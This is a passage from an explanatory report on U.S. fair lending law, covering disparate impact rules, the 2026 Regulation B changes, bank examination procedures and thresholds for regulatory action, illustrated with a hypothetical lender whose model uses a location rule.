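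The Court also limited these claims by requiring the plaintiff to identify a policy that caused the gap in outcomes. The nonprofit lost in 2016 because the trial court found that it had not tied the pattern to a specific policy. Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that opposes broad disparate impact rules, lists two more limits from the Court's decision. Courts have to let a business justify a practice that serves a legitimate purpose, and they may not order a remedy that depends on race.

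An audit of the invented lender would fail the causation requirement if it reported only the 17.5-point gap. It would probably meet the requirement if it also reported the location rule, since removing that rule and approving everyone up to a DTI of 45 narrows the gap by 13 points. If the model is an ensemble of 500 trees, the plaintiff may have to challenge the whole model as the policy. Employment law expressly allows this when the parts of a decision process cannot be separated, but the Fair Housing Act has no such clause.

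The rest of a disparate impact case follows three steps, which HUD, the federal housing department, put into a regulation in 2013.

1. The plaintiff shows that a policy causes a discriminatory effect. The location rule led the invented lender to deny 150 Black and 20 White applicants whom it would have approved elsewhere.
2. The lender proves that the policy is necessary for a legitimate interest. Avoiding defaults is one, but the lender's low scorers with a DTI up to 36 defaulted 10 percent of the time both in Z and outside it. It has no repayment records from Z for low scorers with more debt.
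3. If the lender succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another policy would serve the same interest with less effect. A single DTI limit of 39.5 would do this, since it narrows the gap without reducing loans or adding expected defaults.

The invented lender would probably lose at the second step. Its best chance would be outside evidence, such as other lenders' loans in Z, showing that low scorers there default more often at higher levels of debt. A large enough difference in default rates would also weaken the case for the 39.5 limit.

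### HUD's own rule

HUD has issued three final rules on disparate impact since 2013, according to the law blog Financial Services Perspectives. The 2020 version made claims harder to bring, a federal court blocked it, and HUD restored the 2013 approach in 2023. HUD changed direction again in 2025, when it decided to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination and revoked existing guidance, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

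On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing all of its disparate impact regulations. HUD argues that courts, not agencies, should decide whether a housing practice has an unjustified discriminatory effect, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). The proposal follows an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The repeal was still a proposal in mid-2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group.

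The claim would still exist without the regulation because it comes from the statute as the Supreme Court reads it. Federal appeals courts have also developed their own versions of the three steps. The main loss from removing the regulation would be a single national standard, so which party has to prove a given point could vary by region.

### What changed under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

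From 1977, Regulation B, the regulation under ECOA, told lenders that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The official commentary explained that a neutral practice could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The CFPB deleted all of this in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026. The regulation now states that the effects test does not apply. The bureau also deleted a comment that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged under that test.

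A scoring system may not use race as an input. Age is the only protected characteristic it may use, and only under some conditions. According to the commentary, scoring systems are generally objective, but disparate treatment could occur where a lender combines them with individual discretion. Auditors who find no direct use of race in the model should therefore also examine the underwriters' overrides.

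Deliberate proxies also remain unlawful. The new commentary makes an exception to the ban on impact claims for neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics", if the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". A plaintiff must therefore prove both that the input stands in for race and that the lender meant it to. The same split on Z could be lawful or unlawful depending on why the lender used it.

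- **A manager drew the boundary of Z to keep out Black borrowers.** This is unlawful under both federal laws.
- **The training program found the split in old loan records and nobody noticed.** Location works as a proxy, but nobody intended it to. This is probably lawful under the revised Regulation B, though a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act would remain.
- **An auditor reported the effect and the lender kept the rule.** The outcome is uncertain.

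In the last case the lender would say it kept the rule because it believed loans in Z were riskier. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 Supreme Court decision on the Constitution, supports that defense. It held that discriminatory intent means acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it. The plaintiff could reply that the commentary covers criteria a lender "applied" as well as those it designed. Elsewhere in the rule the CFPB described reckless disregard for the law as a form of intentional behavior, but it was discussing punitive damages, so this is weak support. Emails and meeting notes about why the lender kept the rule would probably matter more than any statistic.

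The ban on deliberate proxies also protects White applicants. If the invented lender reversed its location rule to shrink its denial gap, it would be using location to favor Black applicants. Training several models without race and choosing the one with the smallest gap is harder to classify. The new text does not mention this practice, but in its explanation the bureau strongly opposes changing policies because of their racial results. Some commenters asked the bureau to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Regulation B still provides for self-tests that use information a lender could not consider in a credit decision.

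### Whether the bureau has read the statute correctly

The bureau argued mainly from the wording of ECOA, which forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and contains nothing like "otherwise make unavailable". The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the 1977 regulation, relied only on congressional reports. The bureau added that fear of impact claims could push lenders to balance outcomes by race, which might violate the Constitution. It said this fear could also discourage new kinds of underwriting, including AI models that might expand access to credit.

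Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Critics pointed out that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" when it first recognized disparate impact, in *Griggs*, shortly before Congress wrote ECOA. A 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs* as a guide to applying the act and stated that courts could consider effects. Federal agencies jointly accepted this reading in 1994. Critics also argued that intent is especially hard to prove when a lender relies on an automated model.

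The critics' best legal argument is that the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending has no effects language either, yet the Court held in 2015 that disparate impact claims were available under it. The bureau answers that the same section has an exemption, which ECOA lacks, for appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless if liability always required intent.

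Lower courts have not settled whether ECOA allows impact claims. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, with little analysis, and two have assumed so without deciding. The critics seem to have better evidence of what Congress intended in 1976, but the bureau has a reasonable argument from the statute's text, which recent Supreme Court majorities have tended to put first. According to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the Court may well side with the bureau if a case gets that far.

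### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two fair lending consultancies sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over its final Regulation B rule on May 27, 2026, in federal court in Washington, D.C. They argue that the rule is arbitrary and contradicts the statute, and that the bureau skipped required procedures. They also argue that the rule is invalid because of how the bureau's acting director came to hold the post, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

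The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a separate suit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The suit also challenges new restrictions on credit programs for disadvantaged groups and the narrower ban on discouraging applicants. The narrower ban matters to auditors because lending records leave out people who never apply.

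Lenders have to follow the revised Regulation B unless a court sets it aside. Courts stopped deferring to agencies on what a statute means in 2024, so a borrower can still ask a judge to reject the bureau's reading. Mortgage applicants have less need to do this than people seeking car loans or credit cards, because the Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages.

### State law

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule on December 15, 2025. Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* describes it as putting existing state case law into a regulation that covers employment, housing, lending and other areas. The state's antidiscrimination law also protects more groups than the federal laws do, according to Mayer Brown's *Attention Lenders* (2026).

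The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on September 3, 2026 to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. The association says the rule lets a plaintiff rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that a gap is large or statistically significant. It also says that in housing and home lending, the business has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The association claims that the rule violates equal protection and that federal law overrides it (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). No judge had ruled when the suit began.

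The association argues that the surest way to avoid liability is to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. A lender does run that risk if it sets out to equalize denial rates, as the reversed location rule would help it do, but there are other ways to comply. The invented lender could replace its two debt limits with a single limit of 39.5 and treat every low scorer alike. Proving that nothing better exists is a more serious difficulty. The proofs by Gillis and colleagues work only for linear models, so a lender with a tree ensemble could show at most that a broad, well-documented search had stopped producing improvements. It is unclear whether that would satisfy New Jersey.

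Other states have moved in the same direction. Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026, and New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, according to NCLC. By early September, California legislators had passed a bill to strengthen fair lending enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). The governor had not yet acted on it, so auditors there should check whether it became law.

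### The reasons a lender owes a denied applicant

ECOA also gives denied applicants a right to reasons, and the 2026 rule did not change this part of Regulation B. The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for the denial or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The CFPB wrote in 2022 that lenders are not excused from this duty because their models are too complex to explain. An agency can withdraw guidance like that, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the regulation.

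The official commentary does not require any one method for choosing the reasons for a denial. It suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for applicants who barely passed, and it accepts other methods that give similar results. Shapley values make much the same comparison, so the choice of comparison group matters here too.

For the applicant in Z with a score of 650 and a DTI of 40, debt contributes 0.282 and location 0.275 when the comparison group is all low scorers. If the group is low scorers who were narrowly approved, and applicants are spread evenly around both debt limits, debt contributes 0.61 and location 0.39. Debt contributes more in both cases, but location contributes too much to leave out of a denial letter. A lender that listed only debt in its letters to the 170 people it denied because of their address would probably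 have violated the notice requirement, even if nobody could prove discrimination.

The letters still give an auditor limited information, because a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The applicant might learn that the property's location mattered, but not that the debt limit there was 36 instead of 45.

### Which evidence supports which claim

In this table, disparate impact means a claim under the Fair Housing Act or state law. It includes claims under ECOA only if a court rejects the bureau's reading of that law.

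| Evidence | Legal claim it supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Race is an input, or a decision changes when only race changes | Disparate treatment | Whether the lender used this version of the model |
| Reading the model or swapping locations reveals a proxy | Disparate impact: the policy and its causal link to the gap | Whether the lender intended it to stand in for race |
| Emails, design notes or override records show why the lender adopted or kept a rule | Disparate treatment, including by deliberate proxy | How many applicants the rule affected |
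| Raw denial gap | None alone under federal law | Which policy caused the gap |
| Residual gap after controlling for everything that plausibly influenced the decision, except clear proxies | Disparate treatment, as indirect evidence | Whether unrecorded factors explain it |
| Residual gap after controlling only for factors with a business justification | Disparate impact: the size of the effect | Which policy caused it |
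| Gap concentrated in one subgroup | Either claim, by showing where to look for the policy | The cause within that subgroup |
| Marginal Black borrowers default less than marginal White borrowers | Either claim, as a sign of a higher bar | Why the bar was higher |
| Similar default rates in and outside Z | Disparate impact: weakens the lender's justification | How the people it denied would have repaid |
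| Rebuilt model with a smaller gap and similar performance | Disparate impact: a less discriminatory alternative | Whether it would perform as well on future applicants |
| Denial letters omit a principal reason | Violation of ECOA's notice requirement | Whether race played any part |

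## When regulators step in, and when they should

Bank regulators' main tool against discrimination is the fair lending examination. Examiners screen a lender's records, compare individual loan files and ask the lender to explain any unequal treatment. These examinations are better at catching a biased underwriter than a biased model, and since 2025 most federal agencies have narrowed what their examiners look for.

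### From a denial gap to the Justice Department

Examiners have generally worked from the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued in 2009 with the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) and a savings bank regulator that no longer exists.

An examination can't cover every product at every office, so examiners first look for warning signs. These include large racial differences in denial rates, a higher share of withdrawn or incomplete applications from minority applicants, vague underwriting rules and frequent overrides of credit scores. Higher denial rates in minority neighborhoods may point to redlining. If an office denied fewer than five minority applicants, examiners usually choose a different focus. They make exceptions for extreme patterns,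 such as when a lender approves almost all of 100 White applicants and denies all four Black applicants.

Examiners also check a sample of the lender's HMDA records against its loan files, because errors in the records could create or hide a racial gap. At lenders that use credit scoring or make many mortgages, agency policy may call for a regression. At other lenders, examiners review the files without a regression first.

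Examiners concentrate on marginal applicants, because the agencies have found that discrimination is more likely when a file is neither clearly strong nor clearly weak. Underwriters have more discretion over these files, and a loan officer's help can decide the outcome. Examiners sample denied minority applicants and approved White applicants separately. The invented lender denied 275 Black applicants and approved 900 White ones, so examiners would start with 75 to 150 of the denials and 100 to 300 of the approvals.

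For each reason for denial, examiners find the denied minority applicant who came closest to meeting the standard, then look for approved White applicants who were no better qualified. Suppose that among the Black applicants the invented lender denied for debt, the closest had a credit score of 650 and a DTI of 37. The lender approved 60 low-scoring White applicants with DTIs above 36 and up to 45, most of whom had more debt than this applicant. A random sample of 300 White approvals would include about 20 of the 60, so examiners would probably notice that the lender had approved White applicants with more debt.

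Examiners also have to account for lenders helping some applicants more than others. In one example from the procedures, a lender counts a White applicant's overtime pay, which lowers his DTI to 42, but doesn't do the same for a denied minority applicant, whose DTI would have fallen from 46 to 41. The examiner should therefore compare 42 with 41.

### What the lender can say in reply

The lender then gets a chance to explain. It may say that two applicants were close calls, which examiners accept if the files had different strengths and weaknesses but not if the files were identical. Examiners are skeptical of a "gut feeling" unless the lender can name a specific fact behind it. A lender may lawfully favor a relative of an important customer.

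Examiners may accept a weakness in a denied applicant's file as the reason for the denial only if the lender relied on it at the time. This rule matters because, as the Boston study showed, examiners can find a legitimate-looking reason for nearly every denial.

The invented lender would say the denied applicants wanted property in Z. In a similar example from the procedures, a lender says it is too risky to lend north of 110th Street. Most residents north of the street are Black, and those to the south are White, so examiners may treat that statement as a reference to race. They could also ask for evidence that Z is riskier, which the invented lender does not have.

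If the lender's explanation fails, examiners write up the apparent violations and consult their agency about enforcement. They enlarge the sample when they can't tell whether the cases are isolated. If a bank regulator has reason to believe a lender engaged in a pattern or practice of discriminatory denials, ECOA requires the regulator to refer the lender to the Justice Department, which can then sue.

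### Why comparing files works poorly for a model

Comparing files would catch the invented lender because its rule is so simple. A lender using an ensemble could nearly always point to some input on which the approved White applicant did better. Examiners would never find a contradiction by ranking applicants by the model's own score, because a fixed cutoff gives every approved applicant a better score than every denied one, whatever the model learned from past loans.

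For scored loans, the procedures therefore focus on overrides. For example, if an underwriter approved a White applicant below the cutoff, examiners check whether the reason also applied to a Black applicant whom the lender denied with the same or a better score. This check tests the underwriter's decisions but not the model.

Examiners may also request every input, the values it can take, the cutoffs and the lender's own analyses of disparate impact. They would learn that the invented tree uses location. But the procedures have one sentence on disparate impact and scoring algorithms, which refers examiners to their agency's supervisory staff and doesn't help them test a model with 500 trees.

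Federal law lets lenders keep the results of a "self-test" private. A self-test creates information that loan records do not contain. A regression on the lender's existing files is a "self-evaluation", which the law does not protect, so examiners may ask for it.

### Which agencies still examine, and for what

In its July bulletin *Fair Lending* (2025), the OCC announced that examiners would no longer request or review banks' disparate impact analyses, but would still screen HMDA data and examine banks for disparate treatment. The FDIC made a similar change in August (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC removes disparate impact from exam manual*, 2025), and the NCUA followed in September (Reg Report, *‘Disparate impact’ being written out of NCUA exam, supervision processes*, 2025).

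In October 2025 the OCC went further and deferred all fair lending examinations until January 31, 2026, according to an internal email described in Bloomberg Law's *OCC Pauses Fair Lending Exams Even as It Probes ‘Debanking’* (2025). The pause gave the OCC time to reorganize its examination teams while the Justice Department and HUD reassessed their priorities, according to Cooley's *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams*. It is unclear whether examinations resumed on schedule. In early 2026 Senators Warren, Van Hollen and colleagues asked the OCC, FDIC and NCUA to restore disparate impact to their manuals.

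The Federal Reserve seems to have changed least. After the FDIC's announcement, Alix, research director at the trade publication Bank Director, wrote that the Federal Reserve had not made a similar one. In December 2025, the Federal Reserve told lenders that its examiners still looked for redlining, pricing disparities and weak compliance systems, according to Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed’s 2025 Interagency Webinar*.

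On July 23, 2026, the CFPB revised its procedures for examining lenders. Examiners still review a lender's models, but the bureau removed disparate impact from the procedures, along with the question of whether a lender has mapped its branches, applications or loans, according to Financial Services Perspectives. Black and colleagues quote an earlier memo in which the bureau ruled out redlining and bias cases that rest only on statistics.

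The 2009 procedures did not include planning examinations around disparate impact, so these changes affect model reviews more than file comparisons. A location rule that a model learned in training, and that nobody intended as a stand-in for race, would now probably pass most federal examinations. The lender's denial letters might still be a problem if they omit location as a reason. The CFPB told lenders in December 2025 that it would focus on systemic failures to send the required notices, which could include such omissions.

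### The four-fifths rule on the invented lender

The best-known threshold for a racial gap comes from employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80 percent of the rate for the most-selected group. In lending, the test compares approval rates.

The invented lender approved 72.5 percent of Black applicants and 90 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.806, so it passes the 0.8 threshold. If it had denied six more Black applicants, the ratio would have been 0.799 and it would have failed, although nothing about its conduct changes at the threshold.

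The result also depends on which applicants the auditor includes. The ratio is 0.71 among all low scorers and 0.33 among low scorers with a DTI above 36 and up to 45, where the denial gap is 50 points. High scorers have a ratio of 1 and make up 65 percent of all applicants, which raises the overall ratio enough to pass.

When a lender passes the rule, regulators therefore learn little about whether its tree contains a discriminatory rule. They can't infer much about the cause of a failure either, since a lender that uses only sound risk factors can fail if its applicants differ enough in risk.

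### Statistical and practical significance

A gap is statistically significant if chance would rarely produce one as large, and practically significant if it is large enough to matter. The table compares the invented lender with two other hypothetical lenders, using the same z-score test and 1.96 cutoff as for subgroups.

| Lender | Black applicants denied | White applicants denied | Gap (points) | Approval ratio | z-score |
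|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented lender | 275 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 17.5 | 0.81 | 10.0 |
| Very large lender | 5,250 of 50,000 | 5,000 of 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 2.6 |
| Very small lender | 3 of 10 | 10 of 100 | 20 | 0.78 | 1.9 |

Only the very small lender fails the four-fifths rule, and its gap could easily be due to chance. A lender that ignored race and denied 13 of these 110 people would deny at least three of the ten Black applicants about 10 percent of the time. If the very small lender had denied one fewer Black applicant, its approval ratio would be 0.89, which passes.

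A significance test flags the other two lenders, including the one with a gap of only half a point. That gap amounts to 250 extra denials, more than the 170 that the invented lender made because of location. A regulator should therefore consider the number of people affected as well as the size of the gap.

The thresholds are useful for deciding where to look next, but neither test shows that the gap is discrimination. The thresholds work better on the residual gap and on large segments than on the raw gap for the whole lender.

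### What lenders test, and why they bother

Black and colleagues found that every lender represented in their 35 interviews had a fair lending team, and that most sorted their models by risk and tested the riskiest most thoroughly. The common measures were the approval ratio, the difference between groups' average scores measured in standard deviations, and the residual gap from a regression. But lenders chose different measures and thresholds, and an engineer who had seen several institutions doubted that any two worked the same way.

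One lender compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate. The lender considered the model low risk if it did not widen the historical difference between groups. The invented tree could easily pass this check, because the lender has no repayment history for the people it denied in Z.

Most participants said they mainly looked for fairer models by dropping one input at a time and retraining. A former regulator said companies seldom go further, and several engineers thought the method no longer worked for complex models. Lenders were wary of newer methods because they feared using race data in development would count as disparate treatment.

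The separation between modeling and compliance staff makes this worse. At some lenders, the compliance team tells developers to change a model without showing them the results, so the developers must guess what to fix. One lender gave developers a tool that estimated bias without revealing anyone's race, but limited how often they could use it to keep them from inferring race from repeated runs.

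Business managers usually decide whether to adopt a fairer model, and many will accept almost no loss of performance. One participant described developers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a racial gap. The criticism seems fair, although a lender could reply that it tolerates the slippage only because retraining is costly.

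Participants blamed much of the variation on regulators, who had never set an official threshold, and some wanted one. Clear guidance had standardized practice before, when BISG became common across the industry after the CFPB published its paper on using the method to estimate race. A fixed threshold for the approval ratio would probably have drawbacks, though, because lenders could tune a model to pass it, as the invented lender could by reversing its location rule. Guidance on what a lender must test and document would be harder to exploit.

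Participants said they did this work mainly because of examinations. A lawyer at one lender said the team worried more about an unpleasant examination than about lawsuits. But fear of regulators did not guarantee a serious effort. Some lenders mostly produced documents to justify the model they already had, and one often skipped testing because its lawyers thought ordinary credit data needed no defense.

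The study did not include small lenders or state regulators, and people who agree to discuss their fair lending work may come from the more careful institutions. The interviews took place before the CFPB changed Regulation B. If lenders tested for disparate impact mainly because of examinations, they may have cut back since then, but there is no comparable study from after the change.

### What lawsuits and settlements have changed

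Private lawsuits are difficult because plaintiffs rarely have the lender's model. In 2022 Bloomberg used public HMDA data to report that Wells Fargo had approved a smaller share of Black applicants than White applicants for refinancing. A proposed class action followed in California, but on August 5, 2025 the court refused to let it proceed as a class action. The plaintiffs had focused on the difference in denial rates without offering classwide evidence that Wells Fargo caused it, according to Chernin and colleagues.

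The ruling does not show that the bank treated applicants fairly. An audit of the model could provide the missing evidence, since a split on location applies the same rule to every applicant who reaches it.

Government cases seem to have had more effect. In *Enforcing Fair Lending*, Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026) studied all fair lending legal actions from 1991 to 2023. After lenders settled claims of discrimination against Black borrowers, they denied significantly fewer Black applicants, enough to offset the extra disparity they had shown relative to their competitors before the case. Other banks in the same city also changed their decisions. One lawyer whom Black and colleagues interviewed described how this can happen. The fair lending team at that lawyer's lender used each new settlement to argue for higher standards.

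A drop in a lender's denial rate for Black applicants after a lawsuit is good evidence that litigation changes lending, but weaker evidence that it reduces discrimination. The lender might fix a biased rule or approve riskier Black applicants to avoid another lawsuit, and either would lower the rate. Regulators may also sue lenders in years when their racial gaps in denials are unusually wide, and some of those gaps would have narrowed anyway.

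A settlement can remain in force after government policy changes. In August, Martinez (2026) reported in *Feds lose bid to terminate Lakeland Bank's Biden-era redlining deal* that the federal government had failed to end a redlining settlement early. Opponents of ending it had argued that Provident Bank, which bought Lakeland in 2024, still had to pay out millions of dollars from a mortgage subsidy fund.

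### The case for restraint and the case for vigilance

Bhutta and colleagues conclude that more vigorous enforcement can do little to narrow the denial gap further, because most of it reflects recorded differences in credit risk. They expect more from policies that improve those records, for example through better credit history data. Unfounded fear of discrimination may also discourage Black families from applying.

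Enforcement can also push lenders out of a market. *Government Litigation Risk and the Decline in Low-Income Mortgage Lending* (Frame, Gerardi and colleagues, 2025) examines Justice Department lawsuits in the 2010s over alleged fraud in the FHA insurance program, which led to more than $5 billion in settlements. The banks involved and others like them left the program abruptly. FHA lending fell by 20 percent in the areas that had relied on them most, without better underwriting or fewer defaults. A fair lending case should not have the same effect on approvals, because it punishes a lender for loans it refused rather than loans it made, but a lender that fears any large penalty could still leave.

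The argument that enforcement would change little applies mainly to disparate treatment, which is all that Bhutta and colleagues tried to measure. It also concerns the national average, which would barely change if regulators found the lenders with much wider gaps. Finding them could still matter a great deal to the applicants those lenders deny.

Bhutta and colleagues caution that open discrimination could become more common if enforcement were relaxed. Interviews by Black and colleagues suggest that scrutiny may be part of the reason the remaining gap is small. If regulators stopped examining lenders because the gap is small, it could widen.

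Complaints are unlikely to substitute for examinations. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* counted 20,805 housing discrimination complaints to nonprofit groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The alliance, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, doesn't see the drop as a sign of less discrimination, since threats to federal funding had led most of the groups to cut services. These complaints concern all kinds of housing, and more than half are about disability. A person denied by the hypothetical lender would have little reason to complain, because they can't see that someone with the same score and debt got a loan across town.

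### Weighing false alarms against missed discrimination

The more evidence regulators require before they act, the fewer fair lenders they accuse and the more unfair lenders they miss. Examining lenders in stages reduces false accusations, but an unfair lender that passes the first stage is not examined further.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 lenders have a discriminatory rule. A screen based on lending records flags 80 percent of these lenders and 10 percent of the others, which is 40 guilty lenders and 95 innocent ones. Only about 30 percent of the flagged lenders are guilty, so penalizing a lender based on the screen alone would usually be unjust. Examiners then confirm the rule at 90 percent of the flagged guilty lenders and wrongly accuse 5 percent of the flagged innocent ones. In total, the regulator correctly identifies 36 guilty lenders, wrongly accuses about five innocent ones, and misses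 14 guilty ones, ten of them at the screening stage.

A looser screen might flag 95 percent of guilty lenders and 20 percent of the others. The roughly 100 additional examinations would catch about seven more guilty lenders and wrongly accuse about five more innocent ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of an examination and the harm it prevents. The largest initial sample for the invented lender is 450 files, which would take one employee 11 weeks to prepare at the Boston study's pace of about an hour per file. The lender's location rule causes 170 people to lose a loan in one round of applications, so a modest chance of finding such a rule could justify the work.

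The same reasoning gives a general rule. If C is the cost of acting against an innocent lender and B is the benefit of acting against a guilty one, a regulator should act when the probability of guilt exceeds

C/(B + C).

A regulator should have stronger evidence before taking a more severe step. If a mistaken request for data does a twentieth as much harm as a justified one does good, a 5 percent chance that the lender is guilty is enough to request data. If punishing an innocent lender does nine times as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good, the regulator should be at least 90 percent sure of guilt before punishing. These thresholds depend on judgments about harm and benefit.

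### A graded rule for stepping in

The following scale is a synthesis of the examination procedures and the research on lending models. No agency has adopted it.

| Step | Evidence that warrants it | What this means for the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Data request | A residual gap that is unlikely to be chance, or a wide gap in one segment that also appears in fresh data | A gap of 10 points after controlling for score and DTI, all of it from one segment |
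| Examination | The gap remains after the lender supplies the missing risk factors, or its explanation does not match its files | Every one of the 170 denials in that segment is for a property in Z |
| Ordered model change | A specific input or rule causes the gap, and the lender cannot justify it or could use another model that performs as well on new applicants | Moving the property changes 280 decisions, and a single DTI limit of 39.5 performs as well |
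| Penalty | Race was an input, the lender used a deliberate proxy, underwriters overrode the model unequally by race without a legitimate reason, or the lender misled applicants or examiners | Depends on emails or other records of why the lender adopted and kept the rule |

A data request should cover the type of model, its inputs and cutoffs, the override records, and the results for versions the lender discarded. An examination should include a copy of the model so that examiners can swap input values and compute feature contributions themselves. Direct evidence of discrimination, such as the use of race as an input, justifies skipping the early steps.

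When a regulator orders a change to a model, the order should name the rule that the lender has to remove or replace. It should not set a target for the racial gap, because the lender could meet the target by reversing the rule. The regulator should also check the new model on later applications, since some gains disappear on new data.

Lenders may owe remedies to people they have already turned away. Under the procedures, regulators check whether a lender's plans for correcting violations include offering credit to people it improperly denied, compensating them and telling them their rights. At the invented lender, all 170 people denied over location would have received loans under the limit it used elsewhere at the time, but only about 67 would qualify under a new limit of 39.5. The 170 figure seems the better basis for compensation because it reflects how the lender treated everyone else.

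Federal bank examiners who look only for disparate treatment could still use the first two steps. If nobody intended to use location as a proxy for race, the third step would be left to HUD, the Justice Department or a private plaintiff under the Fair Housing Act, or to a state with its own disparate impact law.
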